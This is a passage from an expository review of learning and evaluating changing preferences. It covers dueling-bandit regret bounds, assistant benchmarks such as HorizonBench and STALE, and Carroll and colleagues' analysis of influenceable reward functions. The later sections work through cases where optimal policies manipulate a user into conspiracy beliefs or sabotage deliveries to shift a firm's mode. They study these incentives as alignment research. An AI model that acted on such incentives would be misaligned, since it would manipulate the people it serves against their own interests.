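Many changes in preferences do not change which option is best. Kleine Buening and Saha give an example in which option 1 beats each of the other two 55% of the time in every round, while the preference between options 2 and 3 reverses every round. Their algorithm, ANACONDA, has a regret bound that depends only on how often the best option changes, and it does not need to know that number in advance. It drops options that have clearly lost over some stretch of time, but brings them back at random moments to check whether they have improved. When it has dropped every option, it starts again.

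Even a change of winner may be harmless if the old winner remains nearly as good. A *significant shift* happens only when no option has stayed safe, meaning that every one has built up substantial regret over some stretch since the last such shift. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, asked whether a system can achieve a regret of order √(KLT), where L is the unknown number of significant shifts. They proved that it can if the preferences in every round meet two conditions. If an option's margin is its chance of winning minus 50%, and option 1 ranks above option 2, which ranks above option 3, the conditions are:

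- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** the margin of 1 over 3 is at least as large as the margin of 1 over 2 and the margin of 2 over 3.
- **Stochastic triangle inequality:** the margin of 1 over 3 is no larger than the other two margins added together.

If either condition can fail, no method can guarantee this rate. In Suk and Agarwal's proof, a coin toss in each round decides whether option 1 is certain to beat option 3 or certain to lose to it. Option 2 nearly ties with both, so it is always safe and no significant shift happens. But the coin toss makes the result of every comparison 50–50, so the system cannot learn which option is safe. Any method therefore has a regret of at least T/8 in some such case. The same kind of cancellation made isolated comparisons useless for a firm that was in economy mode and speed mode equally often.

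The softmax choice rule satisfies both conditions. For example, if neighbouring options differ in reward by 1, the two smaller margins are 23 points each and the largest is 38, which is more than either smaller margin but less than their sum. A firm whose managers vote may violate the conditions, because different majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Changing the benchmark removes the need for conditions on the preferences. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (Suk and Agarwal, 2024) uses the *Borda winner*, the option most likely to beat a randomly chosen opponent. A system can track significant shifts in this winner under any preferences, but more slowly. The paper also proves a result for Condorcet winners that requires only that one option beats each rival by at least as much as any other option does. This result counts approximate changes of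 winner, so a change doesn't count if some option stays close to the best throughout.

| Result | Changes that count | Condition on preferences | Order of regret | Must know the number of changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and Gupta | Any change | A Condorcet winner exists | √(SKT) | Yes |
| Kleine Buening and Saha | Changes of winner | A Condorcet winner exists | K√(ST) | No |
| Suk and Agarwal, 2023 | Significant shifts | Both conditions above | √(KLT) | No |
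| Suk and Agarwal, 2024 | Approximate changes of winner | One option beats each rival by the most | K^(2/3) S^(1/3) T^(2/3) | No |
| Suk and Agarwal, 2024 | Significant shifts in the Borda winner | None | K^(1/3) L^(1/3) T^(2/3) | No |

In the table, S is the number of changes of the type listed in that row. Halving the average regret per round takes four times as many rounds if total regret grows as √T, and eight times as many if it grows as T^(2/3).

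These guarantees apply to long runs and are of little use to a firm that answers one comparison a week. With ten schedules and two switches, √(SKT) is about 32 after a year, but the worst possible choices would give a regret of only 26. The limit becomes informative only after 80 comparisons, and later still with the omitted constants and logarithms included. Under these limits, a return to economy also counts as another change, even if the firm has been in that mode many times before.

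## Testing whether an assistant follows a changed preference

An assistant that acts on an outdated preference may have failed to retain what its operator said, missed the change, or detected the change without acting on it. These faults need different fixes, so a useful test has to distinguish them. One such test is to change the operator's record one piece at a time and see which changes make the answer wrong.

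Suppose the delivery firm tells an assistant in spring that it wants the cheaper schedule, then asks for a schedule in autumn. A tester could prepare four versions of what happens in the months between.

| What the record contains | Right schedule | What a wrong answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Cheaper | The assistant can't find or use a stated preference |
| The firm loses its largest customer over late deliveries | Faster | It didn't infer the change |
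| The same loss, and a manager says that speed now comes first | Faster | It can't act on a change that someone has stated |
| The firm moves its accounts to new software | Cheaper | It treats irrelevant events as changes |

If an assistant fails only when the firm loses the customer and nobody states the new priority, it can remember an old preference and act on a new one, but it has trouble working out what the loss implies.

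Real conversations rarely show when or why someone's preferences changed, which leaves testers unsure of the right answer. Most researchers therefore simulate the users.

### A question from HorizonBench

*HorizonBench*, which appeared in April 2026 and was substantially revised in November, first uses a program to set a simulated user's preferences and when they change. Language models then write six months of conversations to match. When a life event changes the user's preferences, it changes two to five related ones together. The user mentions the event without stating the new preferences, although later conversations sometimes express them.

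One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, Chen asks for support after a breakup and responds well to stories and imagery. A restaurant fire, a community rebuilding effort and a national heritage award follow, and by November Chen prefers step-by-step plans. In December, Chen is nervous about a radio debate the next day and asks for a boost of confidence. The assistant has to choose between five replies:

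- a story about a lone advocate walking to City Hall, which fits the September preference
- three steps to write on a card and rehearse, which fits the current preference
- questions to reflect on
- a list of quick tips
- sympathetic reassurance

All five replies suit the moment, so only Chen's current preference determines which one is right. A model that chooses the story, which matches Chen's old preference, could be guessing if it does so once, but repeated choices are informative. A model that spread its wrong answers evenly over the four wrong replies would choose the story in 25% of its errors. The researchers also compare each model's accuracy on changed and unchanged preferences, because simple forgetting should affect both.

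### Results for 25 models

The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, and 59% of the questions concern a preference that has changed. Claude Opus 4.5, the most accurate of the 25 models in the main test, answered 52.8% correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. Every model chose the old preference in more than 25% of its wrong answers, averaging 29.2%. Every model was less accurate on changed preferences, by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

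These differences are consistent but small. The models got about 75% of the questions on changed preferences wrong, and 29.2% of these errors were outdated answers instead of 25%, which is only about three extra outdated answers per 100 questions. The models did nearly as badly when nothing had changed, so most of their errors were not caused by the change in preference.

The excess of outdated answers also came mainly from conversations written by one of the three language models used to generate them. The old preference made up 38.2% of wrong answers on conversations written by OpenAI's o3, but 25.7% and 24.6% on those written by the other two. The accuracy gap was about the same for all three sets, so it is stronger evidence that models fail to update.

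Long gaps between conversations do not explain the failure. The researchers built shorter histories in which the user had last expressed the preference within the previous two weeks. The accuracy gap widened to 5.7 points, and the old preference made up 47.7% of wrong answers.

Many assistants search the conversation history for passages that resemble the current question instead of reading all of it. With a standard keyword search, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2%. The search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%. The conversation and the question can have few words in common, as when one is about a fire and the other is about a radio debate.

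### Why the scores are so low

The researchers began with 45,006 candidate questions. They showed each one to five models without the full history and kept it only if all five answered wrongly. This removes questions that a model can answer from the wording of the replies alone. Five random guesses would all be wrong 33% of the time, but only 9.4% of the questions were kept, so the models must often have identified the right reply from the wording.

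In the remaining questions, the right reply tends to look less appealing than the others to someone who doesn't know the user, so a model that ignores the history and picks whatever sounds best can score below 20%. When the researchers kept every question that at least three of the five models had missed, average accuracy rose by 11.9 points and the best model reached 73.7%. The 52.8% is useful for comparing models on the same questions, but it does not mean that a good assistant misjudges its users about half the time.

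### The newest models

The researchers tested GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon separately, on 200 questions. In one version, they kept only the conversations that expressed the old preference, mentioned the life event or expressed the new preference. This cut the typical history from 117,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 5,300. In another version, they added one sentence in which the user stated the change.

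| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra, correct | GPT-6 Astra, chose old preference | Gemini 4 Argon, correct | Gemini 4 Argon, chose old preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 29.5% | 63.5% | 19.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 38.0% | 58.0% | 23.5% |
| Relevant conversations, with the change stated | 49.0% | 24.5% | 69.0% | 17.0% |

Neither model did better with the shorter history, so the amount of text was not the main difficulty. The added sentence raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. An irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox did not change GPT-6 Astra's accuracy but raised Gemini 4 Argon's by 4.6 points. That rise may be chance, but it makes the evidence that Gemini 4 Argon benefited from the information itself weaker.

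To check that the new preferences could be inferred at all, the researchers gave three people the old preference and the user's side of the conversation about the event for 60 of the questions. At least two of the three chose the intended new preference on 86.7% of these questions. Their task was easier than the models', because they knew which preference to consider and which event mattered. On the 42 questions where all three chose the intended answer, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3% with the full history and Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2%.

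### How often life events change preferences

To set a realistic rate of preference change in the simulation, the researchers followed 160 people for 13 weeks. In each of seven surveys, participants described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. They rated the same six again two weeks later. An event counted as changing preferences if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Of the 470 events that took place or were under way, 17.5% met this criterion, and the simulation uses a rate of 15%.

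The figure depends heavily on the definition. It would be 46% with a threshold of two points and 7% with a threshold of four. The figure also isn't compared with one for people whose plans fell through, so some of the movement may be the ordinary inconsistency that Keswani and colleagues found in answers about kidney patients. The researchers also released ratings for cancelled and delayed events, which would allow that comparison. The participants were not typical of the public, since 87% worked in data annotation or AI training and nearly all were under 40.

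Even so, most events left most preferences roughly where they were. An assistant that assumed a change after every event would usually be wrong.

### Knowing about a change and acting on it

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, test separately whether an assistant knows about a change and whether it acts on it. In one example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The assistant then faces three kinds of request:

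- **A direct question:** does the user still cycle to work?
- **A false premise:** since the user cycles every day, can the assistant plan the bike's maintenance?
- **An ordinary task:** can the assistant suggest a commute for this week?

The test has 400 such scenarios. In half of them, the new information is about the same thing as the old, as when someone who lived in Seattle sets up utilities in Portland. In the other half, the change affects something else indirectly, as with the broken leg. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave acceptable answers to 55.2% of all requests.

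Chao and colleagues also built a memory system called CUPMem. When new information arrives, CUPMem searches for older memories that it might affect and marks each one as current, outdated or unresolved. They ran the system with GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model. The results in the table are averages over the two halves of the test.

| Request | GPT-4o-mini alone | GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone |
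|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 20% | 90% | 81% |
| False premise | 0% | 77% | 22% |
| Ordinary task | 6% | 38% | 63% |

Explicit tracking helped a great deal with direct questions and false premises, but much less with ordinary tasks, where the request gives no hint that anything has changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on these tasks without any tracking, so acting on a change seems to depend more on the underlying model. Most of an assistant's work is ordinary tasks, and a dispatch system could correctly report the firm's new priority and still plan the old schedule.

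An assistant can store new information and still answer wrongly. LightMem, a memory system, retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the direct questions but answered 56% of those wrongly. When new evidence arrived and the system retrieved the conflicting old memory, it marked that memory for updating only 3.3% of the time.

### Switching preferences within a lesson

People sometimes complain when an assistant keeps following an old preference, and a complaint is a much clearer signal than a life event. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* tests this with a simulated tutor that has two teaching styles, explaining directly and asking questions. After each reply from the student, a small classifier called a router picks the style for the next turn. The researchers trained the router only on lessons in which the student's preference never changed.

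In the test, each student's preference switched once, unannounced, between the second and seventh of up to eight turns. A student who now wanted questions might reply, "You're just telling me facts again; ask me a real question instead." The table gives the share of replies without an objection.

| Tutor | Whole lesson | Before the switch | At the switch | Next turn | Three or more turns later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
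| Router | 76.7% | 84.9% | 62.5% | 74.3% | 70.7% |
| Base model, with neither trained style | 73.0% | 77.4% | 64.1% | 73.7% | 70.3% |
| Tutor that knew of the switch in advance | 79.2% | 86.4% | 70.8% | 74.7% | 74.0% |

The router adapted without any training on switches, and over the whole lesson it came close to the tutor that knew in advance. But satisfaction with the base model recovered almost as much after the switch, so most of the router's advantage came from choosing well before it. The router picked the newly preferred style at the first opportunity in only 39.8% of lessons, and in 338 of 1,000 it never did. In some of those lessons it had little chance to, because a switch at the seventh turn left only one turn to respond.

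The setup resembles a switching utility model with two stored modes. The results show that the assistant can be slow to recognise which mode is current, even when the student complains.

### Measuring unnecessary updates

An assistant that abandons preferences too easily would score well on a test that contains only real changes. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) therefore scores updates both with and without new evidence. It follows simulated users' opinions on health, politics, personal values and products over 10 to 50 conversations, and places each opinion on a scale from −1 to 1.

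Their measure of *revision accuracy* is 1 minus the assistant's error divided by the size of the real change. If a user's opinion moves from 0.2 to 0.8 and the assistant estimates 0.65, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.6 = 0.75. Their *evidence sensitivity index* compares how often the assistant's estimate moves by more than 0.15 in the two kinds of conversation:

$$\text{ESI} = P(\text{update} \mid \text{new evidence}) - P(\text{update} \mid \text{no new evidence})$$

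An assistant scores 0.5 if it updates in 80% of conversations with new evidence and 30% of conversations without it. An assistant that always updates or never updates scores zero.

With access to earlier conversations, GPT-4o had higher revision accuracy than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.83 against 0.74) but lower evidence sensitivity (0.42 against 0.63). Myakala and colleagues conclude that models good at tracking real changes are worse at resisting false ones. That conclusion relies partly on a third measure, the drift score, which multiplies the change in the assistant's estimate by the change in the user's opinion. This formula is flawed because if the user's opinion hasn't changed, the assistant scores zero, which is perfect, however far its own estimate has drifted. The index is the safer measure, although all seven models that Myakala and colleagues tested are now old.

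A preference can also remain valid without applying to the current request. *PairPref* (2026) has 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same request and the same user preference, but the preference should affect the answer in only one of them. For example, the delivery firm might usually want cheap schedules but pay for speed when it carries medicine. If an assistant mistook the medicine delivery for a change of objective, it would then use the wrong schedule for every other delivery.

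### What explicit mode tracking could repair

None of these studies tested a switching utility model, but they give some idea of how much one might help. The added sentence in *HorizonBench* states exactly what the user now prefers, which is part of what a perfect tracker would provide. Even with that sentence, GPT-6 Astra answered 51% of the questions wrongly and Gemini 4 Argon 31%. Inferring the change was a large part of the difficulty, but not all of it.

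A tracker that stated the current preference right beside the question might do better, since the added sentence was in an earlier conversation. Position can matter a lot. In *When Context Changes* (2026), the user states the new preference outright and later mentions the old one as a past preference. Moving that mention closer to the question raised the share of outdated answers from 14.8% to 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, while GPT-4o gave none in either position.

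A real tracker also has to infer the change before it can record it. *HorizonBench* had GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon read the relevant conversations, write notes on any changed preference and the reason for it, and then answer from the notes. Accuracy was 21.5% and 42.0% respectively, lower than when the models answered directly from the conversations. Writing notes did not fix the models' failure to infer the change, and it probably lost useful detail.

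In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) check an assistant's draft answer against a list of changes from old states to new ones. On *STALE*, a control with the same evidence and number of model calls gained almost nothing, so the improvement came from the list itself. On *HorizonBench*, most of the improvement came from checking the draft at all. The list for that benchmark also came from its records, so the system did not have to discover the changes.

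An assistant may not act on a changed preference even when the change is recorded accurately. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to record each belief about a user and label it with its evidence, the situations where it applies, and whether the user has replaced or withdrawn it. Two other models then answered questions using these records. Each handled replaced preferences correctly in nine of ten constructed cases. When the user had withdrawn a preference and asked the assistant to stop using it, one model succeeded in one of ten cases and the other in two, although the records noted every withdrawal. Plain notes without the labels led to eight correct answers out of ten on replaced preferences, so the labels added little there.

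A switching utility model would have to use its transition utilities to infer from events that a preference may have changed. This is realistic for the delivery firm, whose designers can list features such as late deliveries and lost customers and learn their effects from comparisons. It is much harder for a personal assistant, because nobody will have collected comparisons on how a restaurant fire affects someone's taste for stories. A language model might estimate how much an event changes the probability of each mode, and a belief filter could combine that estimate with later evidence. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhang and Zeng, 2025) gives old data less weight, but this would not replace inferring changes from events, because the system would still have to wait for new data.

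Modes could also help because one event in *HorizonBench* changes several related preferences. A system that had learned which preferences change together could use clear evidence about one to update the others.

### Testing with an organisation

All of these tests involve individual users, most of them simulated. An organisation's objectives appear in contracts, budgets and hiring as well as in what people say, and its members can disagree. A test for the delivery firm should therefore include documents and several speakers. For example, one version could attribute the sentence "speed comes first now" to the board, and another could attribute it to a warehouse supervisor. The test would check that the assistant changes the schedule only when the speaker has the authority to set priorities.

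The testers would also need to know when the firm changed its objective. Managers could keep a dated log, hidden from the assistant, of their decisions and the reasons for them. The log should include returns to an earlier objective and events that might have changed the objective but did not, such as a snowstorm that made one week's deliveries late.

Testers could measure success by counting the points the firm loses. Multiple-choice accuracy would be a poor measure because the timing of a response matters as well as its direction. If a wrong schedule loses the firm 2 points a week, an assistant that follows a real change three weeks late loses it 6 points. An assistant that follows the change at once but also makes five false switches, each lasting a week, loses it 10.

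Such a test would require many firms. If each changed its main objective four times a year, 25 firms would provide about 100 changes a year. If an assistant followed half of them, the estimated rate would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, even if the changes were all independent. Meanwhile, researchers could repeat the 13-week study with managers, asking them to rate their firm's priorities before and after planned events such as budget reviews and contract renewals. This would show how often such events change a firm's objectives, which researchers would need to know to simulate organisations.

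## Deciding which mode's evaluation counts

The dispatch system can judge a one-week schedule by the firm's mode that week, but some decisions last longer. Suppose a carrier requires the firm to commit to one schedule for ten weeks, and the system correctly forecasts four weeks in economy mode followed by six in speed mode.

| Whose scores count | A for ten weeks | B for ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
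| Economy mode's, in every week | 30 | 10 |
| Speed mode's, in every week | 10 | 30 |
| Those of the firm's mode in each week | 18 | 22 |

Even if the forecast and the learned rewards were perfect, the engineers would not know which schedule to choose. A switching utility model predicts how the firm will score a decision at each date, but it does not determine which of those scores should guide the system. Deciding which score to use matters even more when the system's own actions affect which mode the firm is in.

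### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe such cases with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of situations, actions, the probability of each next situation, and one reward function. A DR-MDP has several reward functions, and the person's "cognitive state" determines which one applies. The system's actions can change this state, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, so a mode is one kind of cognitive state. A switching utility model therefore supplies two parts of a DR-MDP, the reward functions and the probabilities of moving between them.

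In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Bob scores the system's actions differently in the two states.

| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

These scores also cover hypothetical cases. In his natural state, Bob would not want the system to show him conspiracy theories even if he had already become a conspiracy theorist.

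Suppose the system maximizes the sum of Bob's scores, using his current state at each step. Doing nothing for H steps earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of

$$-100 + 100(H-1) = 100H - 200$$

This is more than 10H if H is at least 3, so the best policy over three or more steps is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way. That policy earns 800 over ten steps, compared with 100 for doing nothing. The same ten steps would score −1,000 by the standards Bob started with.

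If the system always uses Bob's initial scores and he starts in his natural state, the best policy is to do nothing. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he then lost interest by chance, the best policy by those scores would be to draw him back in.

Carroll and colleagues call a case like this *normatively ambiguous*, because no single policy is best under every reward function the person could have. They also say an objective creates an *influence incentive* if every best policy for it makes the person's reward function change differently than it would if the system did nothing. This includes changes that are only a side effect of pursuing something else.

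A second example uses the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge then, but once she has energy she wants the trainer to nudge her every time. Many people who would object to what happens to Bob would accept the nudge. Any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so designers need other information to tell them apart, such as whether the change in what the person wants depends on false beliefs.

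### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer could give the system. In the formulas below, x is what happens at step t, m is the person's mode at the step shown, and R is the score under that mode. The first three objectives differ only in which step's mode determines the score.

$$\text{Real-time: } \sum_t R_{m_t}(x_t) \qquad \text{Final: } \sum_t R_{m_H}(x_t) \qquad \text{Initial: } \sum_t R_{m_0}(x_t)$$

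The argument for *real-time reward* is that whoever lives through a moment should judge it. Recommender systems that learn from clicks over a long period come close to this objective, because each click reflects the user's state at the time. As Bob's case shows, such a system can increase its reward by changing the person into someone who gives higher scores.

*Final reward* relies on hindsight, since people often understand their choices better afterwards. Standard chatbot training resembles it, because people rate an answer after reading it. But this objective gives no weight to earlier objections. Influencing Bob is the best policy even over a single step, because he ends that step as a conspiracy theorist and scores it at 100 instead of 10.

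*Initial reward* ignores later changes of preference, but it can still give a system reason to influence preferences. A system that learns a reward once and then pursues it indefinitely comes close to this objective. The objective can favour keeping people as they were. For example, a therapy chatbot that learned a user's preferences while he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought might go on encouraging them. It can also favour pushing people away from their initial preferences. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it. Initial reward favours pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, although he would score each later step at −10.

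The next three objectives try to limit the system's influence:

$$\text{Natural-shift: } \sum_t \sum_m q_t(m)\,R_m(x_t) \qquad \text{Constrained: } \sum_t R_{m_t}(x_t) \text{ with } P_\pi = P_0 \qquad \text{Myopic: } R_{m_t}(x_t)$$

In *natural-shift reward*, q is the probability that the person would have been in mode m at step t if the system had done nothing. This allows preferences to mature without letting the system gain by changing them. But people's natural development isn't always good for them, and the objective doesn't reward the system for helping them do better. The objective can also still favour influencing people. Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the system scores his whole life by that ambition and pushes him into poetry.

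*Constrained real-time reward* uses the person's current scores but allows only policies that give every sequence of modes the same probability (P) as it has under inaction (P₀). This prevents influence by definition, but in most of the paper's examples the only policy it allows is to do nothing. It would also forbid the delivery firm's system from making deliveries more punctual, because late deliveries make a switch to speed more likely and reducing them would change those probabilities.

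*Myopic reward* counts only the next step, so the system can't gain from changing later scores. But the system also can't plan ahead, and some kinds of influence increase the reward immediately.

The last two objectives don't depend on the person's mode at any particular date. *Privileged reward* uses one mode, m\*, throughout:

$$\sum_t R_{m^*}(x_t)$$

This works if the designers know which perspective is right, such as that of a person who is well informed and calm, but choosing that perspective is difficult. Derek's case also shows that pursuing one mode's reward can move the person out of that mode.

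The eighth objective, *ParetoUD*, compares each policy π with doing nothing. If V is a policy's expected total score under one mode, the policy must satisfy

$$V_m(\pi) \ge V_m(\text{nothing}) \quad \text{for every mode } m$$

From the policies that pass, the system must choose one that no other passing policy improves on under one mode without doing worse under another. The aim is to ensure that no version of the person would rather the system didn't exist. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Every person Taylor could become would consider staying undecided the worst outcome, so encouraging either career passes.

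When modes disagree, though, ParetoUD is very restrictive. If the delivery firm would run schedule A every week without the system, running B in even one week lowers the total under economy mode's scores. The system could therefore never change to B, even if the firm had been in speed mode for years and asked it to. If managers would otherwise change the schedule by hand to match the firm's mode, ParetoUD compares the system with those schedules instead, and the system can follow the mode too.

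The table gives the best policies for Bob, who starts in his natural state, and for Derek, who starts out ambitious.

| Objective | Best policy for Bob | Best policy for Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Influence, from three steps up | Do nothing |
| Final | Influence | Encourage poetry until the last step |
| Initial | Do nothing | Encourage poetry |
| Natural-shift | Do nothing | Encourage poetry |
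| Constrained | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Myopic | Do nothing | Encourage poetry |
| Privileged, using the starting mode | Do nothing | Encourage poetry |
| ParetoUD | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are small and invented, so they show that these failures can happen but not how often they would with real users.

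### Why neither a long nor a short horizon is a cure

Influencing Bob loses 110 points at the first step, because the system earns −100 instead of 10. It gains 90 at each later step, so two later steps outweigh the loss. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for real-time reward when there are two reward functions. If the system can earn a higher average score per step after a switch than it could ever earn without one, then every optimal policy causes the switch when the horizon is long enough, because the accumulated gains eventually exceed the limited initial loss.

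The theorem assumes that the results of the system's actions are certain and that the switch is permanent. Neither is true of the delivery firm, which switches only with some probability and can switch back.

A shorter horizon gives the system less time to influence someone and benefit from it, but the system may also miss harm that its influence does later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes users lose trust in the recommendations. A system that considers only the next click will show it, unlike one that looks further ahead. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. For the delivery firm, a system with a one-week horizon might skip van maintenance to save money now. The resulting breakdowns would delay deliveries and push the firm towards speed mode.

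Lengthening the horizon could remove one kind of influence and introduce another, such as encouraging addictive habits that take weeks to form.

A system can also have a longer horizon than its designers realize. In 2016, YouTube chose videos by the predicted length of the user's whole viewing session. It chose one video at a time, but the prediction depended on what the user would watch next. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers keep retraining such a system on its own results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the best long-term policy. The same could happen with a dispatch system that ranked each week's schedules by managers' predicted satisfaction over the next quarter.

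### A constant that comparisons cannot reveal

Switching utility models have a further problem with real-time reward. The softmax choice rule uses only differences between rewards, so engineers can add a constant to every reward in one mode without changing any choice probability. The constant doesn't change the probabilities of switching either, because they depend on the transition utilities and the transition prior, not on the mode rewards. It therefore has no effect on the probability of any record of answers, and engineers cannot learn its value from any number of comparisons within modes.

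Adding a constant to a mode's utility is harmless when there is only one mode, because it raises every policy's score equally, but when there are several, it can make one mode more rewarding for the system to be in.

The weighted sums that Basu and colleagues use have the same problem even though they include no separate constant, because the way the engineers describe the features can add one. Suppose the share of late deliveries has a weight of −2 in speed mode and −0.5 in economy mode. The engineers could instead use the share of on-time deliveries, with weights of 2 and 0.5. Both versions predict the same choices, but the second adds 2 to every weekly score in speed mode and only 0.5 in economy mode, which raises speed mode's score by 1.5 points a week relative to economy mode's.

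In the delivery example, the best schedule scores 3 in either mode. If we add 1 to both speed-mode scores, A scores 2 and B scores 4. The firm's choices stay the same, but the system now earns 4 points a week in speed mode and only 3 in economy mode.

Suppose the firm is in economy mode and the system deliberately makes every delivery late for a week. It earns 0 that week instead of 3, and by the earlier transition formula the firm moves to speed mode with probability 0.69. If the firm would otherwise have stayed in economy mode, and no further switches happen, each later week is worth an expected 0.69 points more. Over six weeks in total, the system earns

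$$0 + 5 \times (3 + 0.69) = 18.45$$

compared with 18 for punctual service. The lateness therefore pays, although the firm dislikes late deliveries in both modes and the constant has no basis in anything the firm chose. Over five weeks it would not pay, since the system would earn 14.76 instead of 15.

The incentive to deliver late on purpose is weaker when the model allows for later switches. If no other deliveries are late, a firm in economy mode still has a 4% chance each week of switching to speed mode, and a firm in speed mode has a 23% chance of switching back. The deliberately late week therefore adds only about 2.4 weeks in speed mode on average, however long the horizon. The table gives the smallest constant that makes delivering late worthwhile.

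| Weeks counted, including the late one | Ignoring other switches | Allowing for other switches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.34 | 4.61 |
| 6 | 0.87 | 1.57 |
| 12 | 0.39 | 1.29 |
| 52 | 0.09 | 1.25 |

A constant of 1 is therefore too small to create this incentive if the firm switches back as readily as the model assumes. If the firm stayed in each mode for years, a constant of 0.1 would be enough. The engineers can't rule out either value from comparisons, so they can't tell from the fitted model whether the system has an influence incentive. A constant that favours economy mode could instead give the system an incentive to keep the firm from switching to speed.

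Carroll and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a person's two reward functions differ only by a constant of 20. In one state the person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and in the other the scores are 25 and 20. The person prefers inaction in both states. Yet over ten steps, the policy that maximises real-time reward chooses influence at every step but the last, earning 185 points in total compared with 50 for constant inaction.

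Of the eight objectives, only real-time and final reward depend on such constants. With final reward, if the operator is in speed mode at the end of the six weeks, the constant is added six times, because the final mode's utility is used to score every week. The other six objectives use modes, or probabilities of modes, that the policies being compared cannot change, so a constant affects every policy's score equally.

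Engineers who want to keep real-time reward need another way to compare modes. They could adjust the scores so that the best schedule gets the same score in each mode, as in the original example. That removes the constant but assumes that satisfying the firm matters equally in both modes. They could also ask managers how a good week in economy mode compares with a good week in speed mode, but the answer might depend on which mode the managers are in. If both sides know how the system will use their scores, each also has a reason to exaggerate. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob in his natural state could make his score for influence more negative until influence was no longer worthwhile, but as a conspiracy theorist he could raise his score in response, and this could continue indefinitely.

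Unlike Bob, a firm can often measure both modes in money. If economy and speed are two ways to maximize profit, then profit determines the constant. But then the firm has arguably had one objective all along, and only its view of how to achieve it changes.

### The present self and the others

Philosophers have discussed the same problem for people planning their own lives. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) examines the "present aim theory", on which people should act on what they want now, and the "self-interest theory", on which they should do what is best for them over their whole lives. Carroll and colleagues compare the present aim theory with their initial reward objective. The self-interest theory has no clear equivalent among their objectives, because someone whose values change must first decide what "best" means.

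In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) asks whether a person should decide by past, present or future values, or by some combination of them. Several of the book's examples resemble decisions an assistant might help with. Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension to charity. He favours it now but knows that in retirement he will want to leave the money to his children. Blandine wanted to be a musician for years but no longer does. She receives offers from a band and a university physics course on the same day. Her case raises the question of whether abandoned desires should count at all.

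Another example is a problem for final reward. Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel that would meet her current standards. Writing it would raise her standards, so she would wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. She will regret either choice, so the advice to do what she will be glad of later doesn't help.

Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of the different selves' utilities. For the ten-week commitment, the firm might give economy mode a weight of 0.7 and speed mode 0.3. Schedule A would then score 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4 a week and B would score 1.6, so the firm should commit to A.

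Adding a constant to one mode's scores would not affect this choice, because it would raise both schedules equally, but changing the scale could. If all speed-mode scores were three times as large, B would win by 3.4 to 3.0. The softmax rule sets each mode's scale by how consistently the firm chooses, but managers may answer more consistently in one mode because they are less tired, not because they care more. Carroll and colleagues also note that reasonable weights can still lead to inconsistent plans if someone reassesses them at every decision.

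Someone's later approval is also weak evidence that influencing them was acceptable. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses a test that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed for government "nudges", which steer people's choices without removing any options. Roughly, a nudge passes if the people it affects would judge afterwards, with full information and time to reflect, that it left them better off. Suppose a government nudges someone who prefers to remain childless into adopting. The new parent comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, but only because it changed what they value. Bob would likewise approve of his treatment because it changed what he values.

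One improvement is to require approval both before and after the change. This test would reject the nudge towards adoption and the influence on Bob. Carroll and colleagues describe the first condition of ParetoUD as a general form of such a test. Pettigrew argues that asking at both times still gives the wrong answer in some cases, so agreement between the earlier and later selves may not be enough.

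### Limiting influence or governing it

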